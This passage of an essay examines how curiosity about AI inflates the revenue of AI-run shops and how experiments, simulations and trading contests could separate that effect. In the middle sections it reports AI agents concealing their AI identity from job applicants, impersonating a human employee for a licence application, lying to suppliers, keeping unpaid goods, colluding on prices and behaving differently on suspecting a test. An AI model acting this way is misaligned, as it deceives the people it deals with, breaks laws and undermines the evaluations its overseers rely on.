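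Tew's imitators ran into this problem. In Techdirt's *Sounds More Like The Million Dollar Headache* (2006), a writer tired of their submissions refused to cover even "the first such site in Alberta". Hundreds of copies failed to match the original, according to TechSpot's *What Ever Happened to The Million Dollar Homepage?*. Tew himself tried again with Pixelotto, which charged $2 a pixel and promised half its sales income to one visitor. The winner received $153,000 instead of the expected $1 million, so sales were probably about $306,000. His fame still helped him sell far more than an unknown student could expect, but less than a third of what he had made the first time. PhocusWire's *Six years later travel spin put on the infamous Million Dollar Homepage* quotes him as saying that the idea "only works once and relies on novelty".

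One answer is that first movers in other trades also earn a temporary premium, and their profits are still considered real. In *How Long a Honeymoon?*, Clapp and Hakes (2005) measured such a premium in major league baseball attendance from 1950 to 2002. After allowing for the quality of play, they found that a new stadium raised attendance by 32% to 37% in its opening year. At a 35% increase, about a quarter of the opening-year crowd was there because the stadium was new.

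Attendance stayed above its old level for only two seasons at the multipurpose stadiums of 1960 to 1974, but for six to ten seasons at newer ballparks. A novelty premium can therefore be worth having, and an owner is sensible to plan for it. However, an earning test that lasts a few months could fall entirely within the novelty period, and its result would then be of little use for predicting earnings in later years.

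The stadium figures also suggest that novelty can be local. A new ballpark still drew crowds after dozens of other cities had built one, because most of its visitors lived nearby, whereas Tew's imitators all competed for the same people online. AI-run shops may fall somewhere in between, since the thousandth won't attract tourists from Sydney, but its neighbours may never have seen one and might visit once. The premium would then shrink as AI-run shops spread, but it wouldn't disappear after the first.

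### Can curious visitors become regular customers?

In much of the economy, buyers pay no premium for the novelty of dealing with an AI. A factory manager who buys screws compares prices and delivery dates, and probably doesn't care whether a person or a program answers the supplier's email. An agent's success with AI enthusiasts does little to predict whether it could win that order.

Felix has so far sold mainly to people who are interested in AI agents. It began with a $29 guide to setting up an agent, which it wrote and put on sale overnight. Eliason said he understood the criticism that Felix was "just selling a PDF", and called the guide an easy starting point. The next step was Claw Mart, a marketplace for ready-made agents and skills. The Next New Thing published Felix's own breakdown of $177,417 in lifetime revenue:

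| Source | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Guide and ready-made agent personas | $76,444 |
| Felix's earnings as a seller on Claw Mart | $80,991 |
| Net income from running Claw Mart | $19,512 |
| Polylogue, another product | $470 |

Some of this demand is practical rather than novelty-driven. Someone who wants an agent like Felix has a reason to buy instructions from Felix, just as someone who wants to run a marathon might buy a training plan from a runner. The AI label works partly as a credential, and a human who had built an equally successful agent could have sold a similar guide. But the credential applies to a narrow range of products, and wouldn't help Felix sell something unrelated, such as garden furniture.

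Early attention can still lead to lasting sales if some of the curious visitors become regulars. van Ours (2024), in *No Novelty Effect but a Honeymoon that Lasts*, gives a simple model of this for football clubs. If a club gains *I* new fans each season and loses a fraction *δ* of its existing fans, attendance settles at *I*/*δ*. For example, a club that gains 1,000 fans and loses 10% of its existing fans each season settles at 10,000.

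Now suppose a new stadium attracts 1,000 extra fans in its first season, raising attendance from 10,000 to 11,000, and 100 extra fans in each later season. If 10% of the newcomers drop out each season, the same rate as the old fans, attendance stays at 11,000 because the 100 who arrive replace the 100 who leave. If 50% drop out each season, the gain eventually shrinks to 200, where arrivals and departures balance. The lasting effect depends on both how many new fans keep arriving and how long they stay.

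In three decades of data from the top Dutch league, van Ours found that many new stadiums raised attendance for good, whereas most American studies had found that the increase faded. New stadiums have better seats and views, which fans can enjoy long after the novelty has gone. To build regular trade, a shop that relies on its AI manager to bring people in has to offer them some other reason to return.

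Andon Market does not seem to have built a growing base of regular customers. Shortly after it opened, Luna estimated its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000 a month, against costs of roughly $14,300, according to Observer. Its revenue over five months was about $20,000, or $4,000 a month, so either sales fell after the opening weeks or Luna's estimate was too high.

### A confound for which claim?

Whether novelty demand is a confound depends on the claim being made. Suppose a forecaster uses an AI-run shop's profits to argue that AI managers will soon replace human ones in ordinary shops. Most customers of ordinary shops don't buy because of who manages them, so counting purchases made out of curiosity about the AI would make the replacement look more profitable than it would be.

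Andon Labs' founders make a different claim, which hardly depends on sales. Co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer that a focus on the failures hides how capable the systems are. "And that's what we want to show," he said. Luna found contractors and hired staff, and a visitor's reasons for later buying a mug don't change that achievement. Buyers' motives matter only when someone uses the shop's revenue as evidence that Luna did the whole job well.

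People's motives for paying matter less to the question of whether an AI can come to hold money at all. A dollar from an admirer buys as much computing time or hired help as a dollar from a customer who wanted a product. The tokens that strangers sent to Truth Terminal are therefore relevant evidence, although its creator controlled the wallet. Why people paid still affects how much more money is likely to arrive.

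An agent that had to hide that it was an AI, for example because it was running without its developer's permission or selling on a platform that bans bots, could not profit from buyers' curiosity about AI. Its profit would be Y(AI, ordinary), the profit without the AI label. Public experiments may overstate this profit, or understate it in markets such as Kickstarter, where the label puts people off.

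Andon Labs' agents have already hidden that they are AIs when disclosing it seemed likely to hurt them. Backlund said that in some phone interviews Luna chose not to tell job applicants it was an AI, because this would "likely deter good applicants". Mona, the manager of the Stockholm café, impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it believed officials would give priority to a human.

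An agent that can choose when to reveal that it is an AI could collect money from curious customers and avoid the disadvantages of being known as an AI elsewhere. It might then earn more than it would if everybody knew it was an AI or if nobody did, so its profits would be a poor estimate of what it could earn in either situation.

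## How can curiosity-driven revenue be measured?

The revenue in an AI-run shop's accounts comes from customers who knew, or could easily find out, that an AI was in charge. To work out how much of it came from curiosity, an experimenter needs to compare it with the earnings of a similar shop that isn't presented as AI-run, or with the same shop's earnings after the novelty has worn off.

### The two-by-two design

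Suppose an experimenter opens four similar gift shops, one for each combination of operator and label in the notation introduced at the start. Their invented weekly profits are:

| | Ordinary label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| AI operator | $700 | $1,500 |

The AI earns less than the human under either label, by $300 a week with the ordinary label and by $100 with the AI label. But the AI label adds $800 a week to the AI's earnings, so the openly AI-run shop earns $500 more than the ordinary human-run one (−$300 + $800 = $500). Someone who compares only these two shops will wrongly conclude that the AI is better at earning money.

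The same label is worth only $600 to the human. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Curious customers might, for instance, enjoy an AI's odd choice of stock and forgive mistakes that would annoy them in an ordinary shop. An interaction can also go the other way, as in the earlier example of an office vending machine, where the AI label helped a human operator but hurt an AI that customers could talk into discounts.

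Because of the interaction, the useful comparison depends on who is asking. An owner who replaced an ordinary shop's manager with the AI without telling customers would lose $300 a week. An owner who advertised the new AI manager would gain $500 a week for as long as people stayed curious. For Suleyman's test, the relevant figure is the $700 that the AI earns as an ordinary seller.

The human-run shop with the AI label is a placebo arm. In a drug trial, some patients take a pill with no active ingredient so researchers can see how much of the improvement comes from believing in the treatment. Here, customers believe an AI manages the shop when a person does. If this shop earns $1,600 and the openly AI-run shop earns $1,500, the AI-run shop's revenue is no evidence that the AI made better decisions than a person would have.

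Customers of a placebo shop have to believe that an AI runs it. If customers reach the AI manager of the real shop by telephone, the placebo shop's human manager must also stay out of sight and answer in a synthetic voice. He should choose stock and prices as well as he can. If he ordered 120 eggs to seem more like an AI, the experiment would measure how entertaining he is. The experimenter should also ask customers who they thought was in charge. In the Save the Children chatbot experiment, about a third of participants believed they were talking to a human whichever label they saw.

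Customers of a placebo shop may feel cheated when they learn the truth, and the law may restrict this kind of deception. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested reactions to false claims in both directions. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In every version of the story, the insurer later paid less of a medical bill than the customer expected, and the customer learned whether it had used AI to calculate the payment. Participants then rated how likely they were to renew, from 1 to 7:

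| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 1.95 | 3.06 |

Participants did not judge an insurer more harshly for falsely claiming to use AI than for truthfully claiming it, which is mildly encouraging for a placebo arm. The insurer that secretly used AI scored far below the one that honestly avoided it, and Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla attribute this to a sense of betrayal. However, the secret user scored only slightly below the insurer that openly used AI, so much of the drop could come from dislike of AI deciding medical payments, and people would probably object less to AI pricing a candle.

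### Why four shops are not enough

Four real shops would differ in more than operator and label. One might be next to a busy bakery, and another might have an assistant who arrives late. Suppose such differences make the weekly profits of otherwise identical shops vary with a standard deviation s of $400. With n shops in each of the four groups, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) in the difference between two groups is

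s × √(2/n).

With one shop per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about $566, almost twice the $300 difference the experimenter wants to detect. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require 28 shops per group. The $200 interaction is harder to detect because it is smaller and is a difference between two differences. Its standard error is 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between shops and n is the number of shops per group. Detecting it equally reliably would require 126 shops per group, or 504 across the four groups.

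Switching operators inside one shop, while keeping the sign the same, works better than watching the same four shops for longer, because more weeks of data don't correct for a bad location. Suppose one shop's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $200. If a human and an AI each run it for eight weeks, the standard error of the difference is $100, assuming the weeks are independent, so a $300 gap should be detectable. The experimenter should alternate the operators in short blocks, so that one doesn't get all of December, and exclude the first days after each switch, when customers are still buying stock that the other operator ordered.

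Switching labels back and forth is much less useful, because neighbours who have read that an AI runs the shop will remember it after the sign comes down. An experimenter with one site can measure the operator effect fairly well but has only one good chance to measure the label effect, when the AI label first appears.

### An experiment with paying customers

An online experiment can avoid the shortage of shops by showing different buyers different labels. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this in *Creative destruction*, using a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants over three studies. Human designers had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve a basic game. For the competing games, a language model wrote a single message to the same coding agent, with no human guidance. AI therefore programmed every game, whether the designer was a human or a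 language model.

Buyers tried a game and stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the basic version. A computer then drew a random price between zero and one dollar. If the price was below the buyer's stated maximum, the buyer paid it and played the game. People have no reason to lie under this rule, because they may pay more than the game is worth to them if they overstate their maximum and could miss a game they would have been happy to buy if they understate it.

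Buyers offered an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's designs when they didn't know who had designed the games, and 6.0 cents more when the games were truthfully labeled with their designer. The first gap is the operator effect alone, meaning the effect of who designed the game, and the second also includes the effect of the labels. Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimated label effect of −0.8 cents, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

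The human designers, including professionals from creative industries, had expected their own games to sell for more than the AI's. If an expert panel judges an AI-run shop's products to be bad and concludes that only curious people could be buying them, this result is a reason to check that judgment with buyers who don't know who runs the shop.

Conlon and Schwardmann never told buyers that an AI had designed a human's game, so the experiment had no placebo arm. More importantly, they recruited and paid the buyers, so none of them came because they had heard about a game designed by an AI. The experiment therefore measures how the labels affect people who are already looking at the product.

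Removing the label also doesn't remove people's suspicions. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes an online test in which 11,123 people guessed whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for a picture they had chosen as a favourite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. The pattern held for both AI-made and human-made pictures. People may guess that a human made a picture because they love it, or they may enjoy it more because they believe a human made it.

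Customers of an unlabeled shop may guess in the same way, and if many of them suspect an AI, the shop's profit will not cleanly measure Y(AI, ordinary). Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this in their third study by asking buyers in the unlabeled group to estimate the chance that each game had a human designer. Buyers answered 59.3% on average for the AI's games and 58.2% for the humans' games, so they could not tell them apart.

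### When the AI label drives buyers away

In most experiments on buying, an AI label reduces sales, whereas the two-by-two example assumes that it attracts money. The largest reported fall comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019). In that experiment, either a chatbot or a human worker made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a company, following a highly structured script. Chatbots that didn't reveal their identity sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

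Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect of disclosure was smaller when it came later in the call or when the customer had experience with AI. The study was done years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot, so its 79.7% figure is a poor guide to how customers would react now.

A newer field experiment found a much smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform that uses a voice chatbot to dispatch freight. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed its identity. We can't conclude that the penalty has shrunk since 2019, because a driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than a customer getting a sales call.

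Advertising and product descriptions show the same tendency. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than human experts' ads, but telling consumers that AI had made an ad cut its click-through rate by 31.5%. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes survey experiments with more than 1,000 American adults, in which products were less popular when their descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence. The surveys measured what people intended to buy, so they are weaker evidence than the field experiments.

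An AI label can also increase interest and reduce sales at the same time. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran a field experiment from November 2024 to August 2025 with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform, where the average car cost about $62,000. Six groups saw summaries of customer reviews with different labels, and a seventh saw no summary. Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 people, and the numbers of purchases were:

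| Label on the summary | Strengths and weaknesses | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 85 |
| Written by a human editor | 97 | 110 |
| Written by AI | 38 | 87 |

For summaries that listed both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised the rate of dealer appointments by about 18% but cut purchases by nearly half. Choi and colleagues suggest that people trusted an AI to have read all the reviews, so the strengths drew them to the dealer but the weaknesses put them off buying. For summaries that listed only strengths, the AI label reduced appointments slightly and hardly affected purchases.

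The AI label described the author of a summary, not the seller of the car, so the effect sizes wouldn't carry over to an AI-run shop. But an experimenter who counted appointments would have called the AI label on balanced summaries a success. Visits, calls and followers can mislead experimenters in the same way at an AI-run shop, so they should measure the label's effect in completed sales, net of refunds.

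Saying that a human made something may also affect sales. In the car experiment, people made 97 purchases when a balanced summary was labeled as written by a human editor and 70 when it had no label, although the evidence for that increase is weak. An experimenter should therefore decide in advance whether "ordinary" means saying nothing about the operator or saying that a human is in charge.

These penalties are consistent with the crowds that some AI ventures have attracted, because a label can put off some of the people who see an offer while bringing more people to see it, as with the AI Village fundraisers. If the label multiplies the number of visitors by v and the average revenue from each visitor by r, it multiplies total revenue by v × r.

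Suppose the label reduces revenue per visitor by 31.5%, the same percentage as the fall in clicks on advertisements, so that r is 0.685. The venture gains if the label attracts at least 46% more visitors, since 1/0.685 is 1.46. If the label reduced revenue per visitor by 79.7%, the venture would need almost five times as many visitors. An experiment that shows different labels to different visitors to the same website can measure r but not v. To measure both, the experimenter needs separate shops, each with its own reputation.

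### First purchases and repeat purchases

An experimenter who can't open a second shop can track customers' purchases over time. A person who only wants to see what an AI-run shop is like has little reason to buy there every month, so repeat purchases are more likely than first purchases to reflect ordinary demand.

Suppose an AI-run shop has 1,000 first-time buyers in its first month, and the number of new buyers halves every month after that. Ten percent of first-time buyers come back once a month from then on. Every sale is $20.

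| Month | First-time buyers | Regular customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | $12,000 |
| 3 | 250 | 150 | $8,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 175 | $6,000 |
| 6 | about 31 | about 194 | $4,500 |
| 12 | fewer than 1 | about 200 | about $4,000 |

Revenue in month t is $20 × (200 + 800/2^(t−1)), which falls towards $4,000 as the second term shrinks. The shop would take in about $80,000 in its first year and $48,000 in each later one, whereas multiplying the first month's revenue by twelve would predict $240,000 a year.

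The total falls every month while the group of regular customers grows. Andon Market's five-month total can't show whether something similar happened there, because it combines both kinds of sale. If only 5% of first-time buyers became regulars, monthly revenue would settle at $2,000 instead of $4,000, but the first month's revenue would still be $20,000.

By the end of the second month, the experimenter can count how many of the first 1,000 buyers have returned. If 100 have, the 95% confidence interval for the return rate runs from about 8% to 12%, and long-run revenue would probably be between $3,300 and $4,700 a month. This estimate assumes that someone who returns once will keep coming. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) develops a more careful version of this approach for online businesses, using measurements from a short experiment to predict long-term results. Such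 predictions are most convincing when earlier data show that the short-term measurement predicts the long-term one, but there have been too few AI-run shops to supply much of that data.

In practice some regulars leave, as in the earlier model of football clubs. If 5% of the 200 stop coming each month, the shop needs 100 first-time buyers a month to replace those ten, at the same 10% return rate. If all its first-time buyers come out of curiosity, the shop will eventually lose its regulars too, because once the curiosity fades there will be no new buyers to replace those who leave.

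Counting repeat purchases can overstate or understate curiosity-driven revenue. Someone who buys a single wedding present may be an ordinary customer, while a fan of AI may come in every week to talk to the AI manager. The return rate also depends on the goods, since people buy coffee far more often than vases. An experimenter should therefore compare the return rate with that of a similar shop run by a person, and use card payments or a loyalty scheme to recognize returning customers.

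### How quickly does novelty fade?

Technology companies have the same problem when they test changes to a website. They show the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another group, but some users respond to a change simply because it is new. In most of the cases identified in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), the people running the test had not expected a novelty effect. Big changes that users wanted to explore in the first few days were among the most prone to it.

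Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, estimate how much an effect has changed by comparing the two groups at two points in time. If T is the average result in the group that sees the change and C is the average in the control group, the shift between period 1 and period t is

(T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1).

The same method works for shops. Suppose two AI-run shops, one labeled as AI-run and one with an ordinary label, open in the same week and initially earn the weekly profits from the two-by-two example, $1,500 and $700. Twelve weeks later, they earn $900 and $650. The label effect has changed by −$600 − (−$50) = −$550, falling from $800 to $250 a week. Subtracting the second shop's $50 drop adjusts for the season and for both shops no longer being new.

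The comparison fails if the season affects the two shops differently. Tourists might visit the AI-run shop in August but not the ordinary one, and the drop in its revenue in autumn would then look like fading novelty. It is also a mistake to study only the customers who came back most often. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the users who have seen a change on the most days are probably the most loyal, so they may respond differently from everyone else.

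The Microsoft researchers give an example from the MSN homepage, where a button that used to open Outlook.com was changed to open the Mail app. Clicks on that button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers concluded that confused users were clicking repeatedly, and they stopped the test early. Early activity at an AI-run shop can be misleading for the same reason. Customers at Andon Market had to telephone Luna to learn a price, so a count of calls would have included people who only wanted to buy soap.

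A bad first reaction can fade as well. In another Microsoft test, with about 300,000 users in each group, people who saw a special page after an update viewed 5.1% fewer regular pages over the first three days. By the third week the difference was 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. The penalty for an AI label may also shrink as customers get used to AI sellers, since experience with AI reduced it in *Machines vs. Humans*. A short earning test could then understate what the agent would earn later.

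Novelty wears off at very different speeds. These website effects faded within days or weeks, while the attendance boost from a new baseball stadium lasted from two to ten seasons, depending on when the stadium opened. People see a homepage every day but may visit a stadium only a few times a year, so a stadium takes longer to become familiar. By this reasoning, novelty should wear off sooner in a café than in a gift shop, though local novelty could keep bringing first-time visitors to either. An experimenter should wait until the difference between the labeled and unlabeled shops stops changing, rather than assume that three months is enough.

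Staggering the AI sign across two shops gives another check. The experimenter runs both shops without the sign, then puts it up at the first shop and, six months later, at the second. Both shops now have the same sign, but it is new only at the second. If the second shop sells much more than the first during this period, after allowing for any difference between them before either sign went up, novelty probably accounts for the gap. The shops should be in different cities, because otherwise the second shop's customers may already have satisfied their curiosity at the first. Even in different cities, news coverage of the first shop may reduce curiosity about the second.

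### Cheaper methods

The simplest alternative is to ask each customer whether they would have bought the same thing from an ordinary shop, but people are often poor judges of what they would do. In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than by an AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked buyers to put up real money, telling them about human designers didn't raise what they would pay. The two results concern different products, and buyers may be less loyal to human makers of computer games than of paintings. But survey respondents don't have to spend money to back up their answers, and customers in an AI-run shop might exaggerate their interest in AI to please whoever is asking.

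Factual questions are safer, because a customer can usually say whether they had heard of the shop before that day and whether they knew who managed it. It is better to ask before they pay, and to include people who leave without buying, since a survey of buyers alone misses those the AI label put off.

Online shops can often see which page a customer came from. Suppose that 120 of a shop's 300 sales come from links in articles about its AI manager, 60 come from searches for gifts and 120 have no known source. If we count the first group as novelty demand and the second as ordinary demand, novelty accounts for between 40% and 80% of sales, depending on how many of the unknown sales it produced. This range may still be wrong, because someone who reads about the AI and searches for the shop a week later will be counted as ordinary demand. The novelty count will also include readers who followed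 a link from an article but just needed a birthday present.

Comparing sales before and after press coverage can show how strongly customers respond to publicity. Economists used this method, called an event study, on companies that added ".com" to their names. If a shop normally sells $300 a day and sells $1,000 a day in the week after a television report, the report probably brought in about $4,900, less any rise at neighbouring shops that week. But a report about an ordinary shop would also bring in customers, so not all of the increase is novelty demand. The method also needs a quiet period before the coverage, which is often missing because reporters tend to visit an AI-run shop the week it opens.

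An experimenter can control the timing by raising and lowering publicity. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) uses a similar approach for a different problem. Participants in an experiment may guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly, which economists call experimenter demand (unrelated to demand for goods). Researchers hint to one group that they hope for a high result and to another that they hope for a low one. If the hints are at least as strong as anything participants would have guessed for themselves, their behaviour without such pressure should lie between the two groups' results.

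de Quidt and colleagues tried this on 11 standard tasks with around 19,000 participants. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that the pressure to please researchers is usually modest. Office vending machines could be an exception, because their customers knew the experimenters and many of them enjoyed testing the agent. Anthropic could run the same check by telling staff in one office that the researchers hope the shop will make money, and staff in another that they hope to find its weaknesses. If profits hardly differed between the offices, after allowing for any difference before the messages, we could worry less that customers were helping or sabotaging the shop.

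For a public shop, the experimenter would vary the publicity. In some months the shop would display a large sign and its manager would give interviews, and in others it would do neither. Suppose surveys show that 60% of passers-by know about the AI in the months with publicity, when weekly profit is $1,500, and 20% know in the months without it, when weekly profit is $900. Each percentage point of awareness then corresponds to $15 of weekly profit. If the relationship is linear, the shop would earn $600 a week if nobody knew about the AI.

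The straight line is a guess, and the $600 is too high if the first people to hear about the shop are the keenest. The $900 from the quiet months is still a reasonable upper limit on what the shop would earn as an ordinary seller, provided that the AI label attracts more money than it drives away. A lower limit is harder to find. Researchers in a laboratory can push participants in either direction, but a quiet month only removes some of the publicity. To push the other way, the shop would have to convince customers that a human runs it, which would be dishonest unless a human did.

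## Which tests remove curious buyers, and what do they lose?

A real shop can reduce its publicity, but some people will still know that an AI runs it. An experimenter who wants to exclude curious buyers entirely has to test the agent somewhere else. The main options are a simulation with programmed customers, a financial market where traders care only about the price, and paid work that judges grade on quality.

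### Programmed customers

Andon Labs tests models in its real shops and in a simulated business, *Vending-Bench 2*. In the simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It looks for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

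A program generates the sales from the day of the week, the season, the weather and the agent's prices. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, one model remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product has base sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall when the price rises. A simple formula of this kind is

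daily sales = base sales × (price / reference price)^(−elasticity).

Suppose a machine sells 10 cans a day at $2 each, and demand has a price elasticity of 2. If the agent buys cans for $1 each, its best price is $2 and it earns $10 a day. If it pays $1.50, its best price is $3, sales fall to about 4.4 cans a day and it earns $6.67. Paying an extra 50 cents per can therefore cuts profit by a third, even if the agent sets the best price. This fits Andon Labs' observation that the best models are good at finding cheap supplies. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that one weaker model, GPT-5.1, bought cans of soda for $2.40.

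The programmed customers don't respond to who the seller is, so the AI label can't affect sales. The score is therefore a version of Y(AI, ordinary), but for a very small, artificial market.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances as of 24 September:

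| Model | Alone | Arena, four games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not play |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not play |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition cost GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 about a quarter of their balances, and Opus 5.5 about an eighth. Even the best score is far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could make in a year.

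Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that could get a real business into trouble. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than those it had actually paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. In earlier Arena games, the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms and coordinated prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A real supplier might demand payment or stop delivering, and price-fixing is usually illegal, which matters for a test that requires the agent to earn money legally. However, dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, as Andon Labs said that GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, never lied.

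A simulation also creates a new confound, because the agent may realize that its customers aren't real. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, suspected it was in a test and ranked only 12th. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. We don't know how much money it lost because of its suspicion, but its rank may understate how well it would run a real machine. Another model could benefit from recognizing the simulation if it used what it remembers of the demand formula to set its prices.

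### Does simulated profit predict real profit?

There is little evidence either way. Futurism contrasted the Wall Street Journal vending machine's losses with the $8,000 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in the simulation, but the newsroom used older models and its journalists were trying to make the machine fail.

GPT-5.5 allows a closer comparison between the simulation and a real business. It finished the simulated year with an average of $7,524, but Andon Café in Stockholm was still losing money in November with GPT-5.5 in charge.

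Costs explain part of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit was about $41 a day after a location fee of $2. Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day, so an agent that earned as much there as Astra did in the simulation would lose money. The agents running the real shops also failed at tasks the simulation doesn't include, such as making sure an employee unlocks the door.

Newer models perform better in both kinds of test. Scores in the simulation have risen, and so did profits at Anthropic's office machines, although better tools also helped there. Andon Labs could compare the two more directly by running several models in similar office machines and seeing whether they rank in the same order as in the simulation.

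The simulation's great advantage is that it is cheap to repeat. One simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, so six runs cost less than $5,000. Luna's model bill at Andon Market was about $20,000 for one five-month run, and a single run can't show how much of the result was luck.

### Anonymous markets

In a large financial market, an agent can earn money from people who don't know or care that it is an AI. Someone buying a bitcoin takes the best price on offer and has no reason to pay more because the seller is a language model. The research company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a trading contest with real money, in this setting. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

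Six models received $10,000 each and the same instructions, and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. The final balances on 3 November 2025 come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

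Together, the models turned $60,000 into about $42,300. GPT-5's balance implies a loss of 59%, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* put it at 63%.

Nof1 held another two-week season that ended in December 2025. It put in $320,000 and added American shares, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reported that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions. GPT-5.1 came second, a month after GPT-5 had finished last. The models, markets and rules had all changed, so we can't tell whether the newer versions traded better.

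Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. If six agents with no skill each had an even chance of making a profit, the chance that at least two would profit is 89%. At those odds, an agent with no skill would profit in all four competitions one time in 16, and the chance that at least one of eight such agents would do so is about 40%. The four competitions also ran during the same two weeks, so one lucky guess about the market's direction could have helped in several of them.

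Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the typical size of the swings in return. If a trader's yearly Sharpe ratio is S, then after T years we should expect the average return to be

S × √T

standard errors above zero. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is respectable for a professional, needs about four years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After two weeks, the same trader is only 0.2 standard errors above zero. Large losses are more informative, because an agent that loses more than half its money in a fortnight must have been taking very large risks.

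Publicity can also bring the AI label back. Nof1 published the models' wallet addresses, and viewers could copy their trades through a service called Coinpilot, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*. If thousands of followers copy a model's purchase of a coin, they push up the price, and the model's holdings gain value because of its fame. Copies of a $10,000 account would hardly matter in a market as large as bitcoin's, but with a small memecoin they could produce the same kind of paper value as Truth Terminal's GOAT. Public positions can also hurt the agent, since rivals can see them and bet against it.

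Even a reliably profitable trading agent would show only narrow competence, because it wouldn't have to find out what customers want, deal with a manufacturer or deliver anything.

### Judges instead of buyers

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures whether AI agents can do work that clients have paid people to do. It covers 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork, worth $143,991 in total. The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

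The best rate was 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, so it would be more convincing if the index's organizers confirmed it.

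Nobody pays the agents. The index's "dollars earned" score adds up what human professionals charged for the projects the AI completed successfully, without subtracting the agent's costs. The projects are worth an average of about $600, so an agent that succeeded at 15.8% of them would earn about $95 per attempt if its successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive jobs. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so it could have lost money. At a 41.3% success rate, an agent would earn about $248 per attempt. A freelancer who failed that often would also have to give refunds and would get bad reviews.

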